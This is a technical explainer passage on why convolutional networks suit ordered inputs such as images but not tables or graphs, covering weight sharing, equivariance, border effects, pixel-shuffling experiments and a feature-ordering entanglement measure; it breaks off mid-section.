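# Convolutional Networks on Inputs Whose Rows and Columns Have No Natural Order

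## What does a convolutional layer assume, and which inputs break the assumption?

A convolutional neural network applies the same detectors for small patterns at every position in an array. Researchers developed the design for images. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, traces it to Hubel and Wiesel, who found that cells in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges and bars within a small patch of the visual field. Fukushima arranged such local detectors in layers in his 1980 Neocognitron, and by 1989 LeCun and collaborators had trained a network of this type end to end to read handwritten ZIP codes.

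Many of the arrays that people now feed to convolutional networks are not pictures. A row of a medical table, a matrix of who knows whom in a group, and a matrix of ratings with one row per viewer and one column per film all have a shape the software accepts. But whoever designed the database set the order of the columns in the medical table, and whoever numbered the people set their order in the matrix of who knows whom. Whether a convolutional network is useful on such an array depends on what it assumes about neighbouring entries.

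Assumptions like these, which make a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, are called its *inductive bias*. A learner needs them because many functions can fit a finite set of training examples and still disagree on all other inputs. The plain alternative to a convolutional network is the fully connected network, or MLP, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer and each connection has its own weight. A fully connected layer makes no assumption about how its inputs are arranged. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, attributes the wide use of these layers to their lack of inductive bias, since someone who knows nothing about the input can safely treat it as a flat list of numbers. This is a slight overstatement because the training procedure also favors some solutions over others.

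### From a dense layer to a filter

A convolutional layer is easiest to follow as arithmetic. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* takes a 3×3 array holding the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and a 2×2 *filter* (or kernel) with weights 0 and 1 on top and 2 and 3 below. Lay the filter over the top-left corner of the array, multiply each weight by the number beneath it, and add: 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. Slide the filter one place to the right and repeat, which gives 25. The two positions below give 37 and 43. The four results form the output, which engineers call a feature map. During training the network adjusts the filter weights, so nobody has to decide in advance which pattern to look for. (Strictly, mathematicians call this operation cross-correlation, and convolution flips the filter first. Since the weights are learned, the difference has no consequences.)

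A convolutional layer makes two assumptions. *Locality* means that the informative combinations of entries lie close together in the array, so each output needs only a small window. *Weight sharing* means using the same filter weights at every position. The two are separable, and Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* introduces them one at a time by removing weights from a fully connected layer. A layer from 8 inputs to 8 outputs has 64 weights. Weight sharing makes each weight depend only on the offset between input and output, which leaves 15 weights, one for each offset from −7 to 7. Adding locality, with only the offsets −1, 0 and 1 allowed, reduces these to 3.

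For a 28×28 greyscale image mapped to a feature map of equal size, the same count is as follows, ignoring the constant that each output may add.

| Layer | Assumptions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none about layout | 614,656 |
| Locally connected, 3×3 windows | locality | 7,056 |
| Shared weights, window of any size | weight sharing | 3,025 |
| Convolutional, one 3×3 filter | both | 9 |

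A fully connected layer that maps a greyscale photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels to an output of the same size has a trillion weights, while a 3×3 convolutional filter has 9. In practice a convolutional layer has many filters, each producing its own feature map, or *channel*. A 3×3 layer that turns the three colour channels of a photograph into 64 feature maps has 1,792 parameters, whatever the size of the photograph.

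Besides reducing the number of weights, sharing gives each weight a training signal from every patch of every image. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How Far Can We Go Without Convolution*, estimate that this multiplies the effective number of training examples per weight by several thousand in the lower layers. This only helps if the patches are examples of the same thing. Edges at the top left and bottom right of a photograph meet this condition, but the pairs (age, income) and (income, blood pressure) in a row of a table do not.

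A single 3×3 filter is too small to detect a face, so convolutional networks detect larger patterns by stacking layers. A unit in a second 3×3 layer takes its input from a 3×3 block of first-layer outputs, which together depend on a 5×5 block of the original input. The block of input that can affect a unit is its *receptive field*. Because receptive fields widen with depth, locality in a deep network is a preference for combining nearby entries first, and distant entries can still be combined in the upper layers.

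Between convolutions there are usually *pooling* layers, which have no weights. A pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map, typically 2×2, with its maximum or average. In the usual design, as described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), each pooling step halves the height and width, and the next convolution doubles the number of channels. This halves the total number of values, since there are a quarter as many positions and twice as many channels, although the textbook describes the total amount of information as roughly constant. At the top of the network, *global pooling* often reduces each feature map to its maximum or average over all positions.

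### Invariance and equivariance

Let T stand for a transformation of the input, for instance a shift of an image by three pixels to the right. A function f is *invariant* to T if

f(T x) = f(x),

so that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is *equivariant* if

f(T x) = T f(x),

so that the output is transformed in the corresponding way. A function that answers "is there a dog in this picture?" ought to be invariant to shifts. A function that marks where the dog is ought to be equivariant, since the mark should move with the dog.

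A convolution is equivariant to shifts, and the proof takes one line. In one dimension the layer computes

hᵢ = u + Σₐ Kₐ xᵢ₊ₐ,

where K holds the filter weights, a runs over the offsets in the window and u is a constant. Replace x by a copy shifted v places, whose i-th entry is xᵢ₋ᵥ. The i-th output becomes u + Σₐ Kₐ xᵢ₋ᵥ₊ₐ, which is hᵢ₋ᵥ, the old output shifted v places. This works because neither K nor u depends on i.

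A layer with shared weights is equivariant to shifts, and Dive into Deep Learning proves the converse: among layers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, only those with shared weights are equivariant to every shift. If the input is 1 at position k and 0 elsewhere, the output, leaving out the constant, lists the weights attached to position k. If the 1 moves to k+1, equivariance requires the same list shifted by one. The weights at k+1 must therefore be the same as those at k, and so on along the array. Weight sharing and translation equivariance are thus the same assumption, and anyone who slides a filter over a table is making that assumption about the table.

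A network goes from equivariance to invariance by discarding position at the end. Global pooling does this, since the maximum of a feature map is the same wherever the peak sits. Small pooling blocks do it partially. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, a single response in a 4×4 map moves from the first column to the second, and the 2×2 pooled output stays the same; when the response moves to the third column, it enters the next block and the output changes. François Fleuret notes in his lecture slides *Pooling* that a pooling cell is invariant to any permutation of the entries inside it, which matters for unordered inputs. Unlike pooling within a cell, the filters depend on which entries are next to each other.

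### One filter, three vectors

The filter (1, −1) subtracts from each entry its right-hand neighbour, so it is a crude edge detector. The row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 could be one line of a picture with a dark band in the middle. Shifting it one place to the right, with another 1 entering at the left, gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Listing the original row's entries in the order 7, 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 8, 3 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

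| Input | Vector | Output of the filter (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| Shifted | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Reordered | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 |

Shifting the vector only moves its two edges by one place. Reordering it produces seven edges, so no shift of the original output gives the reordered one. If the network then sets negative values to zero and averages over positions, a common arrangement, the result is 1/7 for both the original and shifted vectors and 4/7 for the reordered one.

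The reordering loses no information. Anyone who knows it can undo it, and a fully connected layer can undo it by attaching its weights to different inputs. A shared filter cannot, because it computes one difference at the same offset everywhere, and the seven pairs of original neighbours now lie at seven different offsets. They are 2, 3, 6, 4, 2, 3 and 6 places apart, and the pairs with equal distances differ in left-to-right order, so no single filter, however wide, can recover all seven original differences.

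### Borders give position away

The proof of equivariance assumed an infinite array, but real arrays have edges, and the filter extends past them at some positions. The most common solution is to pad the array with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. With a 3×3 filter and one ring of zeros, an interior pixel is in nine windows, a border pixel in six and a corner pixel in four, so a pixel's effect on the output depends partly on where it lies relative to the border.

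A convolutional network can use the edges of its input to detect where a feature is, even though it applies the same weights at every position. For example, a filter with weights (0, 0, 1) copies every entry one place to the left. A bright spot at the right end of the array moves inwards, but one at the left end is lost. The global maximum of the output is therefore higher when the spot was at the right end than when it was at the left.

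Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that convolutional networks can learn filters that use the edge of the image to detect position. They pasted the same image patch into the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black picture and trained a network to classify which corner it was in. The network had a single convolutional layer with one 5×5 filter, followed by global max pooling. A translation-invariant network could only guess, but this one made no mistakes. They then added wider and wider black borders around the picture to measure how far the effect reaches from the edge. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, could still locate the patch 128 pixels from the edge. In the 224×224 images usual in this field, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect covers the whole image.

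In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network to decide whether a red block stood to the left or to the right of a green one. Vertical position was irrelevant to the task, but in the training images one class always sat near the top and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement and 8.4% on images with top and bottom swapped. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had mostly learned the position and ignored the colours. With enough padding that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, accuracy was 89.7% on both test sets. Wrapping the image round, so that the left edge borders the right edge, also gave equal accuracy on both sets, but only 73.7%, because wrapping creates neighbours that were not in the original image.

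The wider padding also improved accuracy on real photographs from ImageNet when training data were scarce. With 50 training images for each of the thousand classes, it raised the accuracy of the deeper ResNet-50 from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full training set, the two versions performed about equally.

Skipping positions breaks shift equivariance, as borders do. Many layers move their filter two places at a time (a *stride* of 2) to shrink the feature map. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025), a work on physics simulations, proves that such a layer is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of the stride. In an extreme case, keeping every second entry of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives all ones, but shifting the signal by one place first gives all zeros. Signal engineers call this distortion aliasing, and *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing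 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the ordinary layers of most convolutional networks are prone to it.

How much the leaks affect a trained classifier varies. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) moved 100 small photographs by one pixel in each of eight directions, and a two-layer network kept its prediction in 85% of the tests, failing most often on diagonal moves. The paper attributes the failures to padding and stride, but this network had a stride of 1 throughout, so the remaining explanation is the borders, where a diagonal move also deletes a row and a column of the picture. The same leak occurs in image generators, where the zeros in a pixel's window partly reveal its position in the image, according to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024).

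A convolutional network's ability to use absolute position is mostly a nuisance for photographs but may help with other arrays. In a table, the fourth column always holds the same quantity, and a strictly position-blind network could not identify that column by its position. Kayhan and van Gemert agree that a network should use absolute position where it separates the classes. In practice, then, a convolutional network falls between strict weight sharing and the freedom of a fully connected network, so a good result on a table or a matrix does not prove that the data had translation symmetry.

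### Three kinds of axis

A convolutional layer's assumptions can hold along one axis of an array (rows, columns, or any further axis) and fail along another. For each axis, it helps to ask whether nearness along it means anything, and whether someone could reorder it in a single example, leaving the other examples alone, without changing what that example means.

**Spatial or ordered axes.** The height and width of a photograph, the time axis of a recording and the position of a word in a sentence all have a real order. Neighbouring entries are more closely related than distant ones, and scrambling the order destroys this structure. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) put images, time series and the regular grids of physics simulations in this class in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists. Convolution suits these axes, though one of its two assumptions can hold without the other.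 Dive into Deep Learning has an exercise on spectrograms, which are arrays of sound intensity with time along one axis and frequency along the other. If a note with components at 100, 200 and 300 hertz is moved up by 50 on a linear frequency scale, the components become 150, 250 and 350, which no longer have the ratios of a single musical note. On a logarithmic scale, a shift multiplies every frequency by the same factor, giving for example 150, 300 and 450, which is the same sort of note at a higher pitch. The frequencies have a natural order on both scales, but a shared filter is much easier to justify on the logarithmic one.

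**Axes with a fixed arbitrary order.** The columns of a data table have no meaningful order, but the order is the same in every example. Lin and colleagues use such a table, the HIGGS data set from particle physics, which contains 11 million simulated collisions. Each is described by 28 numbers, of which 21 are measured properties and 7 are functions of those 21. Any of the 28! column orders would have worked as well, provided every example used the same one. The locality assumption fails because columns that matter in combination can be anywhere. Weight sharing is also unjustified, since shifting a row by one column can put an energy where an angle belongs. The only structure left is the identity of each column, which a fully connected network uses.

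**Exchangeable axes.** Some inputs have an axis whose order can change freely from one example to the next. The simplest case is a set, such as the particles from a collision or the points of a three-dimensional scan. The items must be stored in some order, but any order describes the same set. A single output for the whole set should be invariant to reordering, and outputs for individual items should be equivariant.

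A graph, meaning a collection of nodes with links between some of them, makes the same demand in two dimensions. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if node i links to node j, and otherwise a 0. Renumbering the nodes reorders the rows and the columns together. With P for the permutation matrix that carries out the reordering, the new matrix is PAPᵀ, and a property of the graph must satisfy

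f(PAPᵀ) = f(A) for every permutation P.

The rows and columns of a ratings matrix A can be reordered independently, because the rows are users and the columns are films. Reordering the users with a permutation matrix P and the films with another, Q, gives PAQ, which holds the same ratings as A. A function F that fills in the missing ratings should therefore be equivariant to both reorderings: F(PAQ) = P F(A) Q.

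Renumbering the nodes of a graph can change the output of a convolution on its adjacency matrix, even though the graph stays the same. For example, if three nodes in a row are numbered from one end to the other, the adjacency matrix has rows 010, 101, 010. If the middle node is numbered 1 instead, the rows are 011, 100, 100. A 2×2 filter with ones on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives the outputs 0, 2, 2, 0 on the first matrix and 0, 1, 1, 0 on the second. Global pooling does not remove the difference, because both the maximum and the average differ. A graph with ten nodes has 3,628,800 numberings, and a convolutional network would have to learn from examples that they all mean the same thing, whereas some other layers have this symmetry by construction.

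The difference between the second and third kinds matters most for choosing a network. Locality is a bad assumption when the order is arbitrary but fixed, and a fully connected network solves the problem by not making it. A fully connected network is also wrong for an exchangeable axis, because its weights are tied to positions that have no meaning. Reordering such an axis leaves the task unchanged, but neither a convolutional nor a fully connected network has this symmetry.

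The shape of the data does not determine whether an axis has a fixed, arbitrary order or is exchangeable. A matrix of traffic between the same twenty cities, recorded once a day, looks like an adjacency matrix, but its order is fixed and arbitrary because row 7 is the same city every day. If each matrix instead records friendships in a different school class, the rows and columns are exchangeable. A data table read one row at a time has columns in a fixed order, but if a network takes the whole table as a single input, the rows become an exchangeable axis.

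Many arrays have axes of different kinds. Readings from forty sensors over an hour form a matrix with a time axis, where neighbours matter, and a sensor axis, where they usually do not. If the same forty sensors report in every example, the sensor order is fixed and arbitrary. If each example comes from a different set of interchangeable sensors, the sensor axis is exchangeable. A 3×3 filter over this matrix assumes that neighbours matter along both axes. When the sensor order is fixed, an easy remedy is to make each sensor a channel. A convolutional layer has separate weights for each input channel and sums over the channels, as it does with red, green and blue, so it assumes nothing about their order.

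### Two meanings of "permutation-invariant"

The literature uses "permutation-invariant" for two different properties. A *learner* is permutation-invariant if its accuracy stays the same when someone reorders the features of every training and test example in the same way and retrains it from scratch. A fully connected network has this property, apart from random variation due to its starting weights. Those weights treat all inputs alike, so the network can still reach any solution it could reach before, with the weights attached to different inputs. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with images of clothing. When the 784 pixels of every image are shuffled by one fixed rule, a fully connected network does as well as before, even though the images look like static to a person. Convolutional networks lack this property when the original order was informative.

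Lin and colleagues use "permutation-invariant" in this sense when they report results on "permutation-invariant CIFAR-10", a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The label means that the learner may not use knowledge of which pixels are adjacent, even though scrambling a photograph ruins it. When they enlarge the training set with slightly deformed copies of the photographs, they no longer count the task as permutation-invariant, because deforming a picture requires knowing its layout. They also call the HIGGS table permutation-invariant, meaning that its column order is arbitrary.

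In the other sense, permutation invariance is a property of a *function* and concerns a single input. A function f is permutation-invariant if f(x) stays the same under any reordering of x. Duarte and colleagues use this sense when they write that a standard convolutional or sequential model will not in general be permutation-invariant. The sum of a list has this property. A trained fully connected network almost never does, since swapping the age and income values in one patient's record changes the prediction, as it should. A paper can therefore correctly call a fully connected network permutation-invariant in the first sense, even though the same network gives different answers for two numberings of the same graph.

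## What happens to a convolutional network when pixels are scrambled?

Pixels in a photograph have a natural order, so scrambling them shows how much a convolutional network depends on that order. The usual method is to draw one random permutation of the pixel positions and apply it to every training and test image. In a 28×28 image, the pixel from position 1 might always move to position 400, and the pixel from position 2 to position 31. The shuffle loses no information, and a network can learn to undo it from examples, as *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) showed by training networks to reconstruct small images from their shuffled copies. It does separate pixels that used to be neighbours, so the image resembles a row of a data table, whose columns have a fixed but arbitrary order.

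Scrambling each image with a different permutation does more damage than using the same one for all of them. Position 400 holds a pixel from a different place in each image, so no position has a fixed meaning. Only the collection of pixel values is preserved, which still shows, for instance, how much of the image is dark.

The damage has to be measured on new images, because a large network can memorise training examples that have nothing useful in common. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tried both kinds of shuffling on CIFAR-10, and their networks still fitted the training images, even when every image had its own permutation.

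### One permutation for all images

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the shared-permutation test on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The convolutional network was a smaller version of VGG16, a standard design that stacks many layers of 3×3 filters and ends in a few fully connected layers. The comparison network consisted of those last fully connected layers alone. These are the best accuracies on test images:

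| Images | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling barely changes the fully connected network's accuracy, as expected, and its learning curves on MNIST are almost identical with and without shuffling. The convolutional network loses 1.3, 4.7 and 31.6 percentage points. On unshuffled images it led the fully connected network by 0.8, 3.3 and 29.6 points, so shuffling removes the whole lead and leaves it slightly behind. The fully connected network is just the top of the convolutional one, so Ivan got better accuracy on shuffled images by leaving out the convolutional layers.

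Scrambling the pixels reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST because the digits are centred and drawn in much the same way, so the brightness at a given position is good evidence of which digit it is. CIFAR-10 photographs show objects in varying places against varying backgrounds, so a network needs to detect edges and textures anywhere in the image.

Even on CIFAR-10, the shuffled network stays far above the 10% accuracy of random guessing, and its mistakes are similar to those of the unshuffled network. Ships and cars remain its best classes, and it still confuses cats with dogs more than any other pair. Ivan correlated the predictions for each class before and after shuffling and found an average correlation of 0.87. The average for the fully connected network was 0.95. Shuffling makes no difference to that network's task, so its average gives an idea of how much two training runs differ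 anyway.

Ivan also tested milder shuffles. Cutting each 32×32 photograph into 8×8 patches and rearranging the patches reduced accuracy considerably. Swapping each pixel with a random one nearby did too, and accuracy fell quickly as the permitted distance grew. Colour helped limit the loss, since a pixel's three colour values stay together when it moves. On natural images, a network given only one colour channel was about 2 points less accurate than one given all three, but on shuffled images the gap was much larger.

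Attempts to recover the accuracy had little success. The best one replaced all the convolutional layers with two layers of dilated 4×4 filters, which take in pixels spaced four apart and so span 13 pixels in each direction. This network reached 62% on shuffled CIFAR-10, recovering less than 5 of the nearly 32 points lost. A single layer of 8×8 filters did not exceed 60%, and fully connected networks with more layers did not beat the dilated network.

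Ivan explains the gain by arguing that shuffling turns local correlations into long-range ones, which a wider filter is more likely to capture. This is doubtful for a completely random permutation, which makes sixteen pixels spaced four apart no better a sample of the original image than sixteen adjacent ones. The other changes seem a more likely cause, since each filter covered sixteen pixels instead of nine and the network had far fewer layers in which to lose information.

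Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured the cost of shuffling in degrees of freedom. They fixed a network's random starting weights θ₀ and let training change them only along d random directions,

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix and z holds the d numbers that training can adjust. They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of one trained normally. On MNIST, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 adjustable numbers, shuffled or not. LeNet, a small convolutional network, needed 290 for natural digits and 1,400 for shuffled ones. The paper's supplement also lists lower figures for LeNet, 275 and 650. The requirement more than doubles either way, but only the higher figure puts LeNet behind the fully connected network, so this comparison is less secure than Ivan's.

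### A new permutation for every image

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, compared all three conditions in one experiment. They trained a ResNet-50 and a fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST digits, using two optimisers and two stopping rules. The ranges below cover the four combinations of optimiser and stopping rule.

| Pixels | Test error, ResNet-50 | Test error, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
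| Natural order | 1.4–2.5% | 3.1–3.4% |
| One shared permutation | 4.1–6.0% | 3.2–3.4% |
| Independent permutations | 43.7–46.0% | 48.8–49.8% |

Zhang and Louis describe an error of 49 to 50% as near random guessing, which implies that they merged the ten digits into two classes.

Applying the same permutation to every image removes only the neighbourhood structure. This roughly doubles or triples ResNet-50's error but leaves the fully connected network's error unchanged, so the fully connected network now does better. Permuting each image independently also removes the identity of each pixel, and both networks fail. No architecture could do much better, because most of the information about the digit is gone. ResNet-50 does slightly better than guessing, presumably because some digits use more ink than others and shuffling doesn't change the amount of ink.

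They also computed an upper limit on the test error that does not depend on how anyone trains the network. With high probability, the error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of training examples, δ and γ are small probabilities that the limit fails, and P is the probability that a network of the given design labels every training example correctly when its weights are random. P is estimated from an idealised version of the network. It is close to a direct measure of inductive bias, because it is large when the design already favours functions that fit the data. For ResNet-50 the limit is 10.1% in the natural order and 17.0% under a shared permutation. For the fully connected network it is 14.2% in both cases. The ranking of the two networks therefore reverses, as it does for the measured errors, which suggests that ResNet-50 does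 worse on shuffled digits because of its design and not because of poorly chosen training settings.

### Larger images and more data

In *Perceiver*, Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pixels of 224×224 ImageNet photographs, using the same permutation for every image. Their test is milder than Ivan's because they first attached to each pixel numbers that encode its original row and column, so a network could in principle work out where the pixel came from.

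Two of the designs they tested were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Perceiver. A *transformer* treats its input as a collection of items, or tokens, and lets each one gather information from all the others, with weights that depend on their contents. ViT first cuts an image into patches of 16×16 pixels and makes each patch a token. The Perceiver, which the paper introduces, uses a small set of internal vectors that gather information directly from all the pixels.

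| Network | Pixels in one input window | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49 | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 256 | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Transformer on 64×64 images | 4,096 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Perceiver | 50,176 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 50,176 | 70.9% | 70.9% |

ResNet-50 loses almost half its accuracy even though every pixel is labelled with its original position. ViT loses less, probably because only its first step, which cuts the image into patches, depends on which pixels are next to each other. The design of the networks in the last three rows guarantees that their figures don't change. They take in an unordered collection of pixels with position labels, and shuffling the pixels after labelling them leaves that collection the same.

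The last row is closest to Ivan's test because this Perceiver starts with random position labels and has to learn from the data how positions relate. It still beats the shuffled ResNet-50 by more than 30 points. It scores 7 points below the ordinary Perceiver, but that gap does not isolate the value of knowing the grid, because training was unstable and Jaegle and colleagues had to use a version that attends to the image once instead of eight times.

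A convolutional network still did badly on scrambled pixels when it was trained on far more data. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 300 million images, then measured how well a simple classifier could recognise ImageNet classes from each network's features, given five labelled examples per class. When they shuffled all the pixels in each image, using the same permutation for every image, ResNet-50's score dropped by about 75%. The drop was about 45% for their own network, Mixer, which cuts the image into patches and alternates fully connected layers within and across them. Rearranging only the order of the patches and the pixels inside each patch, again in the same way for every image, made no difference to Mixer, because it has a separate weight for each pixel of a patch and for each patch. ResNet-50 still did much worse.

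Image generators and related models show the same pattern. *MixerFlow* (2023) trained models that estimate how probable an image is. On shuffled CIFAR-10, the convolutional models performed much worse, while the performance of a Mixer-based model changed little.

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, measured a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet as they swapped more pairs of pixels, using the same swaps in every image. An image has 25,088 pairs to swap. Accuracy was 82.8% with no swaps, 80.5% after 10,000, 77.5% after 20,000 and 57.6% after 25,000. Keeping a fifth of the pixels in place was therefore enough to prevent most of the loss.

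Another experiment in the same paper complicates the usual reading of these results, that scrambling measures the value of locality. Nguyen and colleagues also trained transformers that treat every pixel as its own token and learn the positions from scratch, so nothing in the design favours nearby pixels. These did slightly better than versions with 2×2 patches. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, a small model scored 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with patches. Removing the assumption of locality from the network therefore did not reduce accuracy, even though removing local structure from the data greatly reduced the accuracy of a network that relies on patches.

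Their explanation is that shuffling also ruins weight sharing, because the same weights are applied to an unrelated set of pixels in every patch. This is a hypothesis that they did not test separately. It is consistent with the arithmetic of convolution, though, because no shared filter can match the scattered neighbours, as with the filter (1, −1) on the reordered row. A scrambled-pixel result is best read as a measure of the combined value of locality and weight sharing.

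### Order at different scales

Ghosh, Gupta and Motani (2019), in *Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks using Spatial Orderness*, put a number on how much order an image has. Take a pixel p, a neighbour q, and a pixel r that is two steps from p. If brightness changes by an independent random amount at each step, the expected squared difference between p and r is twice that between p and q. If someone has shuffled the pixels at random, the two are equal. *Spatial orderness* is the ratio of the two, minus one:

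E[(X(p) − X(r))²] / E[(X(p) − X(q))²] − 1,

where X(p) is the brightness at p. It is 1 for the step-by-step process and 0 after random shuffling.

For example, the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has six runs of three consecutive entries. The first and third entries differ in four of these runs and the first and second differ in two, so the ratio is 2 and the orderness is 1. If the row is reordered to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the first and third entries never differ and the first and second always do, so the ratio is 0 and the orderness is −1. A random reordering has an orderness of about 0 on average.

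Correlation between neighbouring pixels would not serve the same purpose. If each image consists of one random brightness level plus independent noise, all pairs of pixels are equally correlated across the set of images, so shuffling changes nothing and the orderness is 0.

Ghosh and colleagues measured order at a coarser scale by averaging small blocks of pixels into single values and repeating the calculation. They then swapped random pairs of blocks, 6×6 pixels for the two MNIST sets and 8×8 for CIFAR-10. After 30 swaps, the orderness at the scale of the blocks had fallen to about zero, but inside the blocks it was mostly intact.

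Next they trained convolutional networks of different depths on these images. The first few convolutional layers reduced the error regardless of the number of swaps. Further layers stopped helping on the swapped images, and after many swaps they often raised the error significantly. This makes sense because early layers combine pixels within a block, while later layers, which have larger receptive fields, combine blocks whose arrangement no longer means anything. However, each image seems to have had its own random swaps. If so, the networks also couldn't tell which block was which, and some of the extra error would have occurred with any architecture.

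A network's reliance on large-scale order also depends on the task. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained a classifier to tell which of several large collections an image came from. Shuffling individual pixels reduced its accuracy drastically, but shuffling 16×16 patches left it close to the original 82%. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 that identifies the source of an image was 99.43% accurate when 32×32 patches were shuffled and 92.49% accurate when 8×8 patches were shuffled. Both tasks depend heavily on fine texture, which shuffling patches preserves within each patch.

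### Inputs that never had an order

All of these experiments start with images, whose pixels have a natural order. The drop in performance after scrambling measures how much the network benefited from that order, so it is a poor guide to how a convolutional network will do on a data table, which has no natural order. A more relevant comparison is with a fully connected network on shuffled images. In Ivan's experiments, the convolutional network trailed the fully connected one by only 0.4, 1.3 and 2.0 points.

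Even those gaps may not carry over to tabular data. Shuffled pixels are still all brightness values on the same scale, and a photograph is so repetitive that a few randomly chosen pixels give a rough impression of the whole. A filter that slides over age, income and blood pressure has neither advantage.

Independent permutations are an even worse model of a graph, because shuffling each image's pixels separately destroys all the relations between them, while renumbering a graph's nodes preserves every link. The error of about 45% in Zhang and Louis's last condition comes from missing information, whereas a network that does poorly on renumbered graphs has all the information it needs.

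Jaegle and colleagues ran one experiment on data without any grid order. ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional objects in 40 categories, each represented by the coordinates of about 2,000 points. They arranged each object's points randomly on a two-dimensional grid and gave the result to the same kinds of network. ResNet-50 classified 66.3% of the objects correctly, a plain transformer 82.1% and the Perceiver 85.7%. PointNet++, a specialised network for point clouds that also used extra geometric features, reached 91.9%. ViT's accuracy fell from 78.9% with 2×2 patches to 59.6% with 16×16 patches, which group more unrelated points together. ResNet-50 could still classify many objects, probably because each point comes with its own coordinates and a filter can learn something from almost any group of them, but it was about 16 percentage points behind a transformer that ignored the grid.

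## Which data suit local filters, and can features be rearranged to suit them?

If the columns of a table come in the same arbitrary order in every example, an engineer can choose a better order once, before training, and apply it to every row. (Choosing an order separately for each example is a different technique, meant for exchangeable axes.) Choosing a better order requires some measure of how well a data set suits local filters. Spatial orderness compares the values of neighbouring pixels but ignores the label the network has to predict, so it is not quite the right measure.

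### Entanglement between blocks of features

*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) presents a measure that takes the label into account. The measure is adapted from *entanglement* in quantum physics, which describes how strongly two groups of particles depend on each other, with features in place of particles.

Their network is a tree. With N features, where N is a power of two, the first layer combines features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and so on. The next layer combines these pairs into blocks of four, and this repeats until one output is left. Each block passes R numbers up the tree, where R is the network's *width*. Every unit has its own weights, so the network is locally connected but not convolutional. It is a *tensor network*. A tensor is an array with any number of axes, and the network builds a very large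 tensor by multiplying small ones.

Whatever features 1 to 8 contribute to the prediction must fit into R numbers, where R is the network's width, before the network combines it with later features. This is easy if features 1 to 8 matter mostly as a group, but hard if the label depends on many separate combinations of features inside the block with features outside it. Alexander and colleagues call the division of the features into one block of the tree and everything else a *canonical partition*. With eight features in total, the blocks are 1–4 and 5–8, then 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then the single features.

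The dependence across a partition is measured on the *data tensor*, which is built by encoding each feature as a short vector and averaging, over all examples, the label (1 or −1) times the tensor product of the feature vectors. If every feature is a yes-or-no answer, encoded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), the tensor has one entry for each combination of answers. Each entry is the fraction of examples with that combination times their average label.

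Next, arrange these entries in a matrix with one row for each combination of answers inside the block and one column for each combination outside it. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of them one column multiplied by one row, and the *singular values* σ₁, σ₂, … are the sizes of these pieces. The entanglement across the partition is

QE = −Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

This is the entropy of the shares ρᵢ. It is 0 if one piece makes up the whole matrix and ln k if the matrix has k pieces of equal size.

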